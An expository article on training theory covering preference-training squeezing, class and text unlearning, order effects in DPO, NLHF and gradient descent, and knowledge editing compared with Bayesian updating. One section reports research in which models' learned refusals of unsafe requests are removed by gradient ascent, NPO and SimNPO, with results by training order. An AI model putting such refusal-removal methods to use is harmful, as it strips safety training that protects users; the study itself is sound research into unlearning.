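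Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to train the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before preference training, so that the rejected answers were no longer so unlikely. After four further passes, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the standard model's in 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 60%. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which reproduces squeezing without a neural network, instead weakens the training step when its target is already very unlikely.

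### Removing a class of photographs

A developer can avoid squeezing by training the model towards a fixed set of probabilities q instead of only away from an output. The score of each output j then changes in proportion to the difference between its target and current probabilities, q(j) − p(j), so the changes stop when the model reaches the target. The target has to stay fixed, because *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that when researchers kept recalculating the target from the changing model, the output tended to collapse onto the most frequent token.

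Adjusting a classifier's outputs to forget a class goes back at least to 2020, when Baumhauer and colleagues proposed passing its scores through a linear filter. The clearest evidence about what the remaining probabilities should be comes from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, who compared unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained without the removed class. They began with the renormalised probabilities, which differed greatly from the retrained classifiers' outputs. The retrained classifiers concentrated much more of their probability on a few similar classes.

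Their test of the difference uses the removed class's nearest neighbour, which for cars is trucks. The researchers train a small second classifier to distinguish photographs of trucks from those of the other remaining classes, using only the original classifier's truck score. They then run it on photographs of cars and record the percentage it labels as trucks. They did this for every remaining class on three retrained classifiers, and truck had the highest average, 90.1%. An unlearned classifier passes if its percentage is close to 90.1%, so a higher percentage isn't always better.

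When "automobile" was removed from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ten existing unlearning methods scored between 6.5% and 76.7%. SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the removed pictures, scored lowest, even though its classifiers never label a photograph with the removed class and do well on a standard test for traces of removed data. The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) attributes such failures to considering only the removed class's probability. Gradient ascent scored 17.1%, which is consistent with the idea that it lowers the probability of "truck" or shifts the removed class's probability elsewhere, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

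Training towards the renormalised probabilities gave 47.2%, well below the 76.7% from continuing to train on the remaining pictures with no instruction about how to divide the freed probability. This is probably because the original ratio depended partly on the removed pictures. Training on cars had taught the classifier to distinguish them from trucks, and so to give truck a low score for pictures of cars. Renormalisation removes the label "automobile" but keeps truck's score for those pictures low relative to the other remaining labels.

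### Tilting towards similar classes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct the renormalised probabilities by tilting them towards classes that resemble the removed one:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(β · s(y))

where s(y) is the similarity of class y to the removed class and β sets the strength of the tilt. This is the formula for ideal preference training with similarity in place of reward, except that β multiplies here and divides there. With β at zero it reduces to renormalisation. At any other value, two classes keep their ratio only if they are equally similar to the removed class.

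In the car example, if the similarities are 0.5 for truck and 0.1 for ship (both invented) and β is 10, the tilt multiplies the ratio of truck's probability to ship's by exp(10 × 0.4), or about 55. Truck rises from 0.40 to 0.97, and ship falls from 0.60 to 0.03. Truck would overtake ship at any β above about 1.

The tilted distribution provably has the smallest KL divergence from the original among all distributions over the remaining classes with the same average similarity to the removed class. Tilting is therefore the smallest change, by this measure, that shifts probability towards similar classes by a chosen amount.

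Tilting can also bring the distribution closer to a retrained model's if retraining favours similar classes more than renormalisation does. As β increases from zero, the tilted distribution's average similarity rises. Its divergence from the retrained distribution falls until their average similarities match, then rises. Every positive β up to the matching value is therefore an improvement on renormalisation, as are some larger values.

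Suppose a retrained classifier gives truck 0.90 and ship 0.10. With the invented similarities, a β of about 6.5 would match it exactly. Setting β to 10 gives truck too much probability, but the divergence is only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.55 for renormalisation, which applies no tilt. β would have to exceed about 23 to do worse than renormalisation. The proof doesn't give a way to find the matching β without retraining, and the researchers used 10 throughout.

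In their main comparison, the tilted method's figure was 83.6%, closer to the retrained 90.1% than any of the ten alternatives. The pattern held for handwritten digits with "8" removed and for a set of 100 classes with "beaver" removed. A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 varied β:

| β | Cars taken for trucks | Accuracy on the remaining classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (renormalisation) | 47.2% | 94.4% |
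| 5 | 76.1% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.7% |
| Retrained classifier | 90.1% | 94.6% |

A moderate tilt costs almost nothing, while a strong one overshoots the retrained classifier and badly damages accuracy on everything else.

The tilt in these experiments was far milder than in the invented example. Converting the similarities into numbers that sum to one compresses the differences between them. With β at 10, truck gets a weight of 0.15, compared with 0.11 if all nine remaining classes had equal weight. That is about 1.4 times the average for the other eight. The same factor would raise truck from 0.40 to only 0.48 in the car example, leaving ship narrowly ahead. Yet this mild tilt accompanied a rise from 47.2% to 82.1% on the nearest-class test. The test counts how often truck's score crosses a threshold, so its figures aren't probabilities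 of "truck".

It also covers only one of the nine remaining classes. A stronger attack, which uses individual predictions to distinguish unlearned classifiers from retrained ones, was right 71% of the time against the tilted method and 73% against plain continued training, where guessing would give 50%. By that measure, tilting added very little to continued training on the remaining pictures.

The similarities are measured by how closely the weights behind each label's score in the original classifier point in the same direction. Training on the removed pictures helped shape those weights. This is acceptable for imitating a retrained model, but if the original classifier's similarities for cars were mistaken, the tilt would reproduce the mistake. A version that calculated similarity separately for each photograph did worse, at 65.6%. Retrained classifiers apparently treat nearly all cars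 alike, so water in the background of one photograph matters less than the general resemblance between cars and trucks.

All the experiments used small image classifiers. The results don't measure accuracy, because neither "truck" nor "ship" is a correct label for a photograph of a car.

### When the substitute depends on the removed text

In a language model, the closest substitute for a removed answer is often a paraphrase of it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. The model has learned that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the probability of that sentence falls from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now outputs "She mainly writes in English."

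This example used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that weakens as the target becomes less likely. To see whether the example was typical, the researchers sampled answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had another language model rate their similarity to the removed answers. The most probable answers were the most similar. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially raised the probabilities of these answers. Gradient ascent eventually made the model unusable, in one case reducing its output to the repeated word "always", while NPO continued to favour the paraphrases.

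This is consistent with Ren and Sutherland's finding that rephrasings of a rejected answer became less likely. ChatGPT wrote those rephrasings, and none was among the model's most likely answers. The paraphrases in the TOFU experiment were the model's most likely answers other than the original, and squeezing moves probability to such answers.

NPO's answers also resembled the removed ones much more than a retrained model's did. This is the opposite of the mistake with photographs, where the closest substitute was given too little probability. A substitute should take over the removed output's probability only if the evidence for the substitute remains. The pictures that taught the classifier about trucks are still in the training data, and the photograph still looks rather like a truck. But "She mainly writes in English" depends on the same deleted text as the original sentence, and nothing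 in the question suggests that answer. A retrained model might still guess English, so a single answer proves little, but the ratings covered many answers.

These cases require a negative β in the tilting formula, so that probability moves away from outputs similar to the removed one. The bootstrapping method in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* has roughly this effect, because it trains the model against its own most likely answers as well as the original one. With a one-billion-parameter model, the method's stronger version scored 0.61 on TOFU's combined measure of forgetting and general usefulness, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for retraining. With eight billion parameters, its advantage over NPO shrank to 0.01.

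*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose between the two treatments. The method finds the tokens in the unwanted text that are least predictable to the model, which are mostly names, dates and other specific details. At those positions, it sets the memorised token's probability to zero, renormalises the probabilities of the most likely alternatives, and trains the model towards the resulting distribution. Elsewhere in the text, the method keeps the model's original distribution as the target.

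To remove paraphrases as well, the method deletes the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the example of the word and its synonym, this deletes both and multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens by ten. Both versions keep the ratios among the remaining tokens, but they differ in how much content they remove.

On a benchmark of news articles, Hu and colleagues' method reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the removed text from 0.58 to 0.20, close to the retrained model's 0.21. But the model scored only 0.39 on questions about articles it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.55 for retraining. The method uses none of the retained articles, and keeping the original distribution at the predictable positions evidently wasn't enough to preserve the model's ability to answer questions about them.

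## Whether the order of updates matters in trained models

Updates by Jeffrey's rule can give different results in different orders. Field's method multiplies the old probabilities by fixed factors, so the order doesn't matter. Some methods of preference training also multiply by fixed factors, at least in their ideal form, and others don't. Real training adds order effects because it adjusts weights that all of a model's answers share.

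### Two ways to learn from rankings

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, treat preference training as a kind of voting. A rule takes a reference distribution over a list of answers and a batch of people's rankings of them, and returns a new distribution. They ask whether the order of two batches changes the final distribution when the output of the first round becomes the reference for the second.

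Direct preference optimisation (DPO) assumes that each answer x has a positive strength s(x), and that a person prefers x to y with probability s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)). Its ideal result is

π(x) = ρ(x) · s(x)^(1/β) / Z

where ρ is the reference distribution, β sets how strongly training resists change, and Z makes the total one. Suppose there are only two answers and three of four annotators prefer the first. The first answer is then three times as strong as the other. With β at 1, training triples its odds. With β at 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper, training multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

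The strengths s(x) depend only on the rankings, not on the reference model. Holliday and colleagues point out that this makes ideal DPO a case of Field's rule, with s(x)^(1/β) as the weight of the evidence, so the order of the batches doesn't matter.

The result holds only if the developer updates the reference model between rounds. If the original model remains the reference, the ideal outcome of the second round depends only on that model and the second batch, so the first batch has no effect on it. How the data is split matters even when the order doesn't. With β at 1, two batches of four judgments that each favour an answer by three to one multiply its odds by nine, but a single batch of all eight judgments only triples them, because the strengths reflect the proportion of annotators, not their number. Training on the same batch twice would also multiply the odds by nine, which is Garber's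 problem of the repeated glance.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) starts from a game. Two copies of the model each propose an answer, an annotator picks the one they prefer, and each copy pays a penalty for moving away from the reference. The ideal model is the one that plays best against itself:

π(x) = ρ(x) · exp(m(x, π) / 2τ) / Z

Here τ is the size of the penalty, and m(x, π) is the average margin by which annotators prefer x to a rival answer drawn from π. The margin over one rival is the share of annotators who prefer x minus the share who prefer the rival. The formula resembles DPO's, except that π appears on both sides. The rankings' effect on an answer's probability therefore depends on which rivals the model currently tends to give, so no fixed multiplier can represent a batch.

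Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF is sensitive to order at every penalty size. Their proof uses a batch of three annotators who rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the model starts with a probability of one third for each answer, these preferences cancel out and the probabilities stay the same. A second batch contains one annotator, who ranks the answers ABC. With τ at 0.2, updating on the balanced batch first and then on the single annotator gives A 86%, B 8% and C 6%.

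In the other order, training on the single annotator's data brings the model to those same percentages, but the balanced batch now changes them. Nearly every rival answer is now A, which C beats and B doesn't, so C rises to 12% and B falls to 5%. Under DPO, the balanced batch gives all three answers the same strength and has no effect in either order.

### Reversing real batches

The effect can be much larger with real rankings. Holliday and colleagues used CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which people ranked four possible answers to each prompt, with an average of about 17 people per set of rankings. In one example, they split the annotators into two batches and took the reference from a base model that gave almost all its probability to the first answer. Updating on the batches in one order moved nearly all of that probability to the fourth answer, while the reverse order moved it to the second.

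In that reference, the other three answers each began with a probability below 10⁻¹⁹, as can happen when one long text is much more predictable than another. The order of updates can matter even when the reference is uniform. In another example, all four answers began at 25%, and the model ended with 98% on the first answer or almost 100% on the fourth, depending on the order.

With the penalty τ at 0.01, about 18 to 21% of the 1,399 sets of rankings could be split so that the order of updates changed the result by at least 0.01 in total variation. Among those sets, the median change was at least 0.35 for each of the three base models. A penalty of 0.01 is realistic, since the original NLHF experiments reported results at 0.008. The percentages are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped sets with more than 12 distinct rankings and never separated annotators who gave the same ranking.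 But a set counted if even one split met the threshold, so the percentages don't measure how often the order would matter for an arbitrary split.

These calculations concern ideal rules, so Holliday and colleagues also trained models. For DPO, they chose 154 to 199 sets of rankings per model, all ones for which the formula predicted a noticeable change, and trained a separate small add-on to the model for each set. The resulting probabilities closely matched the formula. Under DPO, an extra annotator who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely, in one calculated case lowering its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. An extra annotator who ranks an answer last can also make it more likely. The formula predicted 67 reversals of these two kinds, and 65 appeared in the trained models. So a rule can commute and still respond badly to evidence. Each DPO run used only one batch, so these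 runs didn't directly test whether the order of batches matters.

Nash-MD, the practical algorithm used for NLHF, matched the theory less well. When the theory favoured an answer with almost no initial probability, Nash-MD sometimes moved the probability to another answer that had started with more. These errors grew over two rounds, and the predicted size of an order effect was a poor guide to its actual size. Even so, large order effects appeared in at least a third of the cases where the theory predicted one.

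### Unlearning after several stages of training

The order of earlier training can also affect a later attempt to undo part of it. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where a model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. They assume there are more weights than the data can determine, as in large networks. Two models train on the same datasets, A and B, in opposite orders. Each stage of training fits one dataset while penalising movement away from the previous weights. Both models then unlearn the same examples, called the forget set, by gradient ascent, which raises their squared error on those examples.

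1. The two orders almost always produce different weights. Part of the difference lies in directions that affect predictions on the forget set.
2. A step of gradient ascent depends on the current weights and the correct answers in the forget set. Subtracting one model's step from the other's cancels the correct answers, because they are the same for both. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between the weights, the difference after t steps is Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀. I is the identity matrix, and M depends only on the forget set's inputs and the step size.
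3. In the directions that the forget set's inputs span, multiplying by I + M makes the difference larger. In all other directions, it changes nothing. The difference in the spanned directions therefore grows exponentially.
4. A large enough set of test inputs reveals this growth as a growing gap between the two models' predictions. Eventually the gap is too wide for both models to be close to the same retrained reference.

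For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and the forget set has one example, with input 1 and correct answer y. Each step changes w to w + 2η(w − y), where η is the step size. If 2η is 0.1, the gap between two models' weights grows by 10% per step, whatever y is. A gap of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 49 steps.

The growth in the theorem may begin only after some number of steps, and gradient ascent ruins a language model if it continues for long, so Yu and colleagues tested whether the order matters early on. They trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, learning TOFU's invented facts, solving maths problems and refusing unsafe requests. They moved the refusal stage to each of the four positions and kept the other three stages in the same order. They then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler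 variants, NPO and SimNPO.

Retraining in stages also depends on the order of the stages, so two models with different histories may have different retrained references. This design avoids that problem because leaving out the refusal stage gives the same three stages in the same order in all four cases. A method that met the retraining standard would therefore have to bring all four models to the same reference.

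The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The score is the fall in the average log-probability of the removed refusal and 20 rephrasings, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
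| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The models forgot least when they had learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in their results (they count 14), and both exceptions involved SimNPO on a Qwen model. A model that had just learned the refusals presumably had the most to forget, so the effect isn't a sign that less forgetting was needed. In the largest Qwen model, the refusals even became more likely on average. The score includes rephrasings, which can become more likely when the original wording becomes less likely.

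The size of the gradient may be part of the explanation. In gradient ascent, the gradient shrinks as an output's probability approaches one, so a token at 0.999 gets a gradient one hundredth as large as a token at 0.90. A model that has just learned a refusal is likely to give it a probability very close to one. But the optimiser in these experiments partly compensates for small gradients, and some models that started with nearly identical predictions still diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues suggest that the falling learning rate towards the end of training is another cause, because it leaves the last stage's data especially well fitted.

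The order also affected what other abilities the models lost. For the two largest models, the change in accuracy on maths problems differed by more than 20% between orders, although these models had a lower learning rate during unlearning.

In a smaller experiment on rephrasings, researchers taught a Llama model with 3 billion parameters three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They taught the responses in all six possible orders, then trained the model against one of the compliant wordings. When the model had learned that wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four orders, only the targeted wording fell. The order in which a model learns a sentence and its paraphrase can therefore affect whether removing one also removes the other.

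The theorem covers only gradient ascent in linear regression. Yu and colleagues rely on experiments to extend the conclusion to language models and to other methods that use only gradients from the forget set. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that also use the retained data, that prepare for unlearning during the original training, or that have stronger guarantees based on greater access to the model or its data. According to Yu and colleagues, no method can ignore the training history, match retraining, and use only forget-set gradients all at once for models trained in stages.

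This is consistent with the earlier result that a Bayesian learner can divide out a forgotten datum exactly. The order of the data leaves no trace in that learner's state that could interfere with the division, but it does leave one in a model trained by gradient descent.

### Why gradient descent doesn't commute

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. The best weight is 1 for batch A and −1 for batch B, and each training step moves the weight halfway to the current batch's best value. One step on A and then one on B moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while the reverse order moves it to −0.5 and then to 0.25. In both cases, the final weight is closer to the best value for the batch that came last.

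Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general formula for small steps. Write g for the gradient of a batch's loss at the starting weights, and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. A step on A moves the weights by −η · g_A. This changes B's gradient from g_B to about g_B − η · H_B · g_A, so the weights after both steps are approximately

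w_AB = w₀ − η · (g_A + g_B) + η² · H_B · g_A

For the reverse order, the last term is η² · H_A · g_B. Subtracting gives

w_AB − w_BA = η² · (H_B · g_A − H_A · g_B)

In the example, η is 0.5, both second derivatives are 1, and the gradients are −1 and 1. The formula gives −0.5, which is exactly the change from 0.25 to −0.25. Halving the step size cuts the order effect of a single pair of steps to a quarter. Halving it doesn't help much if the developer takes twice as many steps on A before moving to B, because the effects of the steps add up.

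Sweeney used this formula to predict which of two training orders would give a lower loss on a third dataset. The prediction was right 98.9% of the time with one step of DPO on each dataset, and 72.2% of the time with 20 steps on each. The order of DPO training therefore matters in real networks, and its effect is partly predictable.

The order of updates can matter in a trained network even though ideal DPO provably gives the same result in either order. The proof concerns a distribution over a fixed list of answers, whose probabilities can change without affecting anything outside the list. Training on a second batch multiplies those probabilities by new factors and leaves the first batch's factors in place. In a network, training may stop before it reaches the optimum, and the second batch changes weights that the first batch also used. Training on one batch can therefore partly undo training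 on the other, even if their prompts are different.

Holliday and colleagues set such connections aside, but one of their experiments suggests how much the connections matter. DPO closely matched its formula when they trained on each set of rankings separately. When they trained one Qwen model on 154 sets together, its probabilities for any one set were further from the formula, especially where the formula predicted a large change. A developer therefore can't infer from the algebra alone that two rounds of DPO will have the same result in either order in a deployed model.

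The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, can make the order matter more. Many optimisers, including AdamW, keep a running average of recent gradients. A gradient from early in a short run stays in the average for more steps than one from near the end, so its total influence on the weights is different. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that this makes order effects proportional to the step size instead of its square, so with small steps they are much larger than they would be without the running average.

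He then compared two mixtures of maths and code as training data for a small Llama model, shuffling each mixture 25 times. At the lowest of three learning rates, a comparison using one shuffle of each mixture disagreed with the average result about 17% of the time. At the highest, it disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The mixtures differed only slightly in quality, so the order mattered more than it would in a comparison with a clear winner. Holliday and colleagues carried the optimiser's running averages from one round of Nash-MD to the next, so some of the order effects they measured may have come from the optimiser rather than from NLHF.

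### When the order should matter

Shuffling the training examples provides no reason to change a belief. The examples are the same and their positions are random, so any difference in the result is noise. The developer can measure this noise by repeating the training with several shuffles, as one would with random starting weights.

The order effect in ideal NLHF is harder to excuse as noise, because it follows from the rule itself. Lange defends Jeffrey's rule by arguing that inputs which look the same may represent different evidence. That defence doesn't work here, because the annotators' rankings of the same four answers don't change with the order in which the developer uses the batches. Even if NLHF is looking for a compromise between annotators, and not treating their rankings as evidence about which answer is best, a fair compromise shouldn't depend on which group's rankings the developer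 processed first. If all the rankings are available, the developer can avoid the problem by using them in one batch.

Lange's defence does apply when a stage of training generates its own data. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, studied on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model scores each token. The student's earlier training affects what it writes, and therefore what it learns. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised one student's accuracy on maths and science tests to 38.5%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%. A student that had instead briefly imitated the teacher's correct solutions started distillation with lower accuracy, but reached 35.4% and didn't then decline.

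The two students wrote different answers and so received different corrections, which explains why their results differed. But this doesn't make the first student's decline a sensible response to evidence. The teacher was only 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the first student, whose accuracy fell even as its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's.

Order can also carry information about the world. If a model learns from old news reports and then from new ones that name a different mayor, it should usually believe the new ones. To do this from the training order alone, it would need some record of when it learned each report. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found such a record. They trained a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another, about people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Probes could tell people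 in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probes. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier datasets again, its people then appeared in the record as the most recently learned.

With extra training, the model could also report which stage a name came from, with about 80% accuracy. These experiments don't show that models normally use this information to choose between conflicting claims. Using it would often mislead them, because developers may train on an old document after a new one. The information is also hard to erase. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

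The order of training also leaves traces in the weights. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) took pairs of models that had trained for one step on each of the same two sources, in opposite orders, and used his formula to identify each model's order. He was right in 92% of cases, though the trace faded with further training. His method requires knowing both sources, so it would not recover an unknown training history.

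A developer who wants a model to favor newer reports can include each report's date in the training text. The model can then learn which reports are newer even if the developer shuffles them.

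## Which related facts change when one fact is edited

When a developer edits a language model to name a town's new mayor, the answer to "Who is the mayor married to?" should also change, while the answer to "When did the town build its hall?" should stay the same. It is less clear whether other answers should change. For example, if the old mayor had promised a tram line, should the model now treat the line as less likely? Someone has to decide which answers an edit should affect, and most tests of editing methods are designed as if that decision had already been made.

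### What locality scores measure

*MuEdit* (2026) presents an editing method and measures locality in the usual way, as accuracy on predictions that "should remain unchanged". The people who compile the test decide which predictions those are.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test of whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. In its example, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mike also works at the Illinois institute, and the model passes if it still assigns Illinois a higher probability than MIT when asked where he works. This is reasonable if Humphrey changed jobs. But if the developer made the edit because someone had mixed up the two institutes' staff lists, Mike's workplace may need to change too,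 and the test would then penalise the correct answer.

Locality scores also miss changes they are meant to detect. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits at once to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and varied the penalty for disturbing other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. As the penalty weakened, the standard score on one dataset stayed between 87% and 90%, but the share of supposedly unrelated prompts on which the model's top next token stayed the same fell from 95% to 74%. On a second dataset, that share fell from 83% to 29%, while the standard score was slightly higher than before any edits. Only about a third of the second dataset's locality questions had reference answers that matched the unedited model's knowledge.

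Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output distributions before and after the edit, for example by KL divergence. This also detects changes in the ratios among unlikely answers. Someone must still choose the questions on which the distribution should stay the same.

### Keeping answers or keeping links

An edit usually can't preserve both the answers to related questions and the conditional probabilities that link those answers to the edited fact. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a woman having studied at a film school and 5% to a law school. The probability that she is a producer is 60% if she studied film and 2% if she studied law, or about 57% overall. An edit then swaps the probabilities of the two schools.

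Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability that she is a producer to 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.05. An edit that doesn't change the answer about her occupation keeps this probability at 0.57. Film school can now account for at most 0.05 of that, so the probability that she is a producer given that she studied law must rise from 0.02 to at least 0.55. The overall probability and the conditional probabilities can all stay the same only if her occupation doesn't depend on her school.

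An edit can fail by leaving a consequence unchanged or by changing the answer to an unrelated question. An edit that keeps the relative probabilities of the answers to every other question fixed can miss consequences. For example, if the edit changes which school a person attended, the odds that the person is a producer rather than a politician stay the same, even though they depended on the school.

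Jeffrey's rule avoids this mistake if the model's conditional probabilities are sound and the reason for the edit bears on her occupation only through her school. It can still change the probability of a related fact when it shouldn't, as when a malfunction sets off a fire alarm and the rule raises the probability of a fire. But it never changes the probability of a fact that the model treats as independent of the edited one, so it can't be the cause when an edit corrupts unrelated facts.

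### A Bayesian agent as the standard

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the first formal comparison of an edited language model with an exact Bayesian agent. It also lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what else an edit should change. For example, if an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it is unclear where the model should now place them. If a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, that affects how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

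Which related facts should change also depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven seen so far is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. Discovering that this object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, discovering a green apple is almost no evidence of this. The same edit could therefore correctly lead to different conclusions in two models with different background beliefs.

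Edit requests also rarely name a source, but a Bayesian needs a model of the source to know how to respond to a claim. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives the example of a report that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. If the source is right with probability 0.8 and otherwise uninformative, the probability of heads should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, compared with 0.70 if the source is right only half the time.

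The amount of evidence also determines how firmly a model should hold its new belief. If a probability of 0.95 rests on the equivalent of 20 observations, 20 contrary ones should lower it to about 0.48. If it rests on 1,000, the same 20 should lower it only to 0.93. An edit that specifies only the 0.95 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and generated a corpus of 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts. They also specified which facts depend on which, so that, for example, occupation depends on place of education and citizenship depends on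 place of birth.

The Bayesian agent learns from the same corpus by counting. Its probability for a person's occupation is

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school | person)

where the sum runs over schools. An edit counts as a new observation about the person's school, with a weight of 1,000 or just enough to bring the new school to 0.95. This is Jeffrey's rule with the schools as cells. The formula assumes screening off, since a person's identity affects the occupation only through the school.

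The researchers edited the language model by briefly fine-tuning a small add-on to its weights. In one of 5,000 test cases, they changed the school Grace Stone Coates attended. The agent's most likely occupation for her then changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school, but its answer for her occupation didn't change to politician.

The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a related question. It gives the share of the model's answers that agreed with the agent's.

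| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The same relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Another relation for another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Agreement on dependent facts fell sharply because the agent changed its answers and the model didn't make the same changes. The average error in the model's probabilities for these facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. These edits would have scored almost perfectly on a locality test that covered only other subjects.

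The edits also failed to carry over to logically equivalent sentences. After learning a new fact, the model often didn't accept the same sentence with "is true" added, and the average inconsistency between the two forms rose from 0.40 to 0.52. Its probabilities for sentences with "not", "and" and "or" were incoherent both before and after the edits. Those incoherent probabilities are weak evidence about editing, because such a small model had apparently never learned what the words mean.

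The result for dependent facts has a similar weakness. A model could have reached 97% before the edit by memorising each person's occupation, without learning that occupation depends on school. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether editing broke this dependency or the model never learned it. By contrast, the researchers gave the agent the dependencies in advance.

### Consequences that don't follow

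Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, had already tested whether editing one fact in an ordinary pretrained model also changes the facts that depend on it. Suppose an edit gives Anna a new husband, Ben. Their benchmark tests logical consequences (Ben's wife is Anna), two-step questions (where Anna's husband was born) and questions that use another name for Anna. It also tests whether unrelated facts, such as Anna's birthplace, stay the same. The leading editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

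The logical consequences of an edit have remained difficult to update. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, calls them the most challenging category. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the 2023 benchmark on two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Even when the edit itself had succeeded, the models scored 0.33 and 0.50 on logical consequences.

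### Unrelated facts that change

The way common editing methods work explains how they can corrupt unrelated facts. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, analyse methods that change a layer's weight matrix W to

W′ = W + u vᵀ

The vector v is chosen to respond to the edited subject, and u supplies the change in output. For any other input z to that layer, the output changes by u · (vᵀz). This change is zero only if z is orthogonal to v, which is very unlikely to hold for every other subject the model knows about. The edit therefore also affects subjects that the network represents similarly to the edited one, whether or not they are logically related to it.

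Gu and colleagues edited a Llama model to answer that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that his teammate Steph Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it answered that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still got a perfect locality score. The usual scoring checks only the first token of an answer, so it can miss later errors.

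They also measured how much a model's answers varied between repeated attempts and between paraphrases of a question. This variation rose by 12% to 87% for every method, model and dataset they report. It rose by 16% to 79% even for IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. Some of the increase may therefore come from a conflict between the new claim and what the model already knew, rather than from damage to the network.

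Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured how errors spread between related facts. They built a graph of 432,562 facts, linking those that mention the same person, place or thing. They then fine-tuned four recent models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false updates, such as Lyon being the capital of France. The training data included unrelated questions to protect the models' other knowledge. The researchers tested the models on facts one to five links from each update, and about 36% of the answers that had been correct before fine-tuning became wrong.

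Facts with "popular" answers, which many other facts also mention, were the most likely to change. When two names were nearly identical, 64% of the answers changed, but confusion between similar names explained little of the overall change because such pairs were under 1% of the total.

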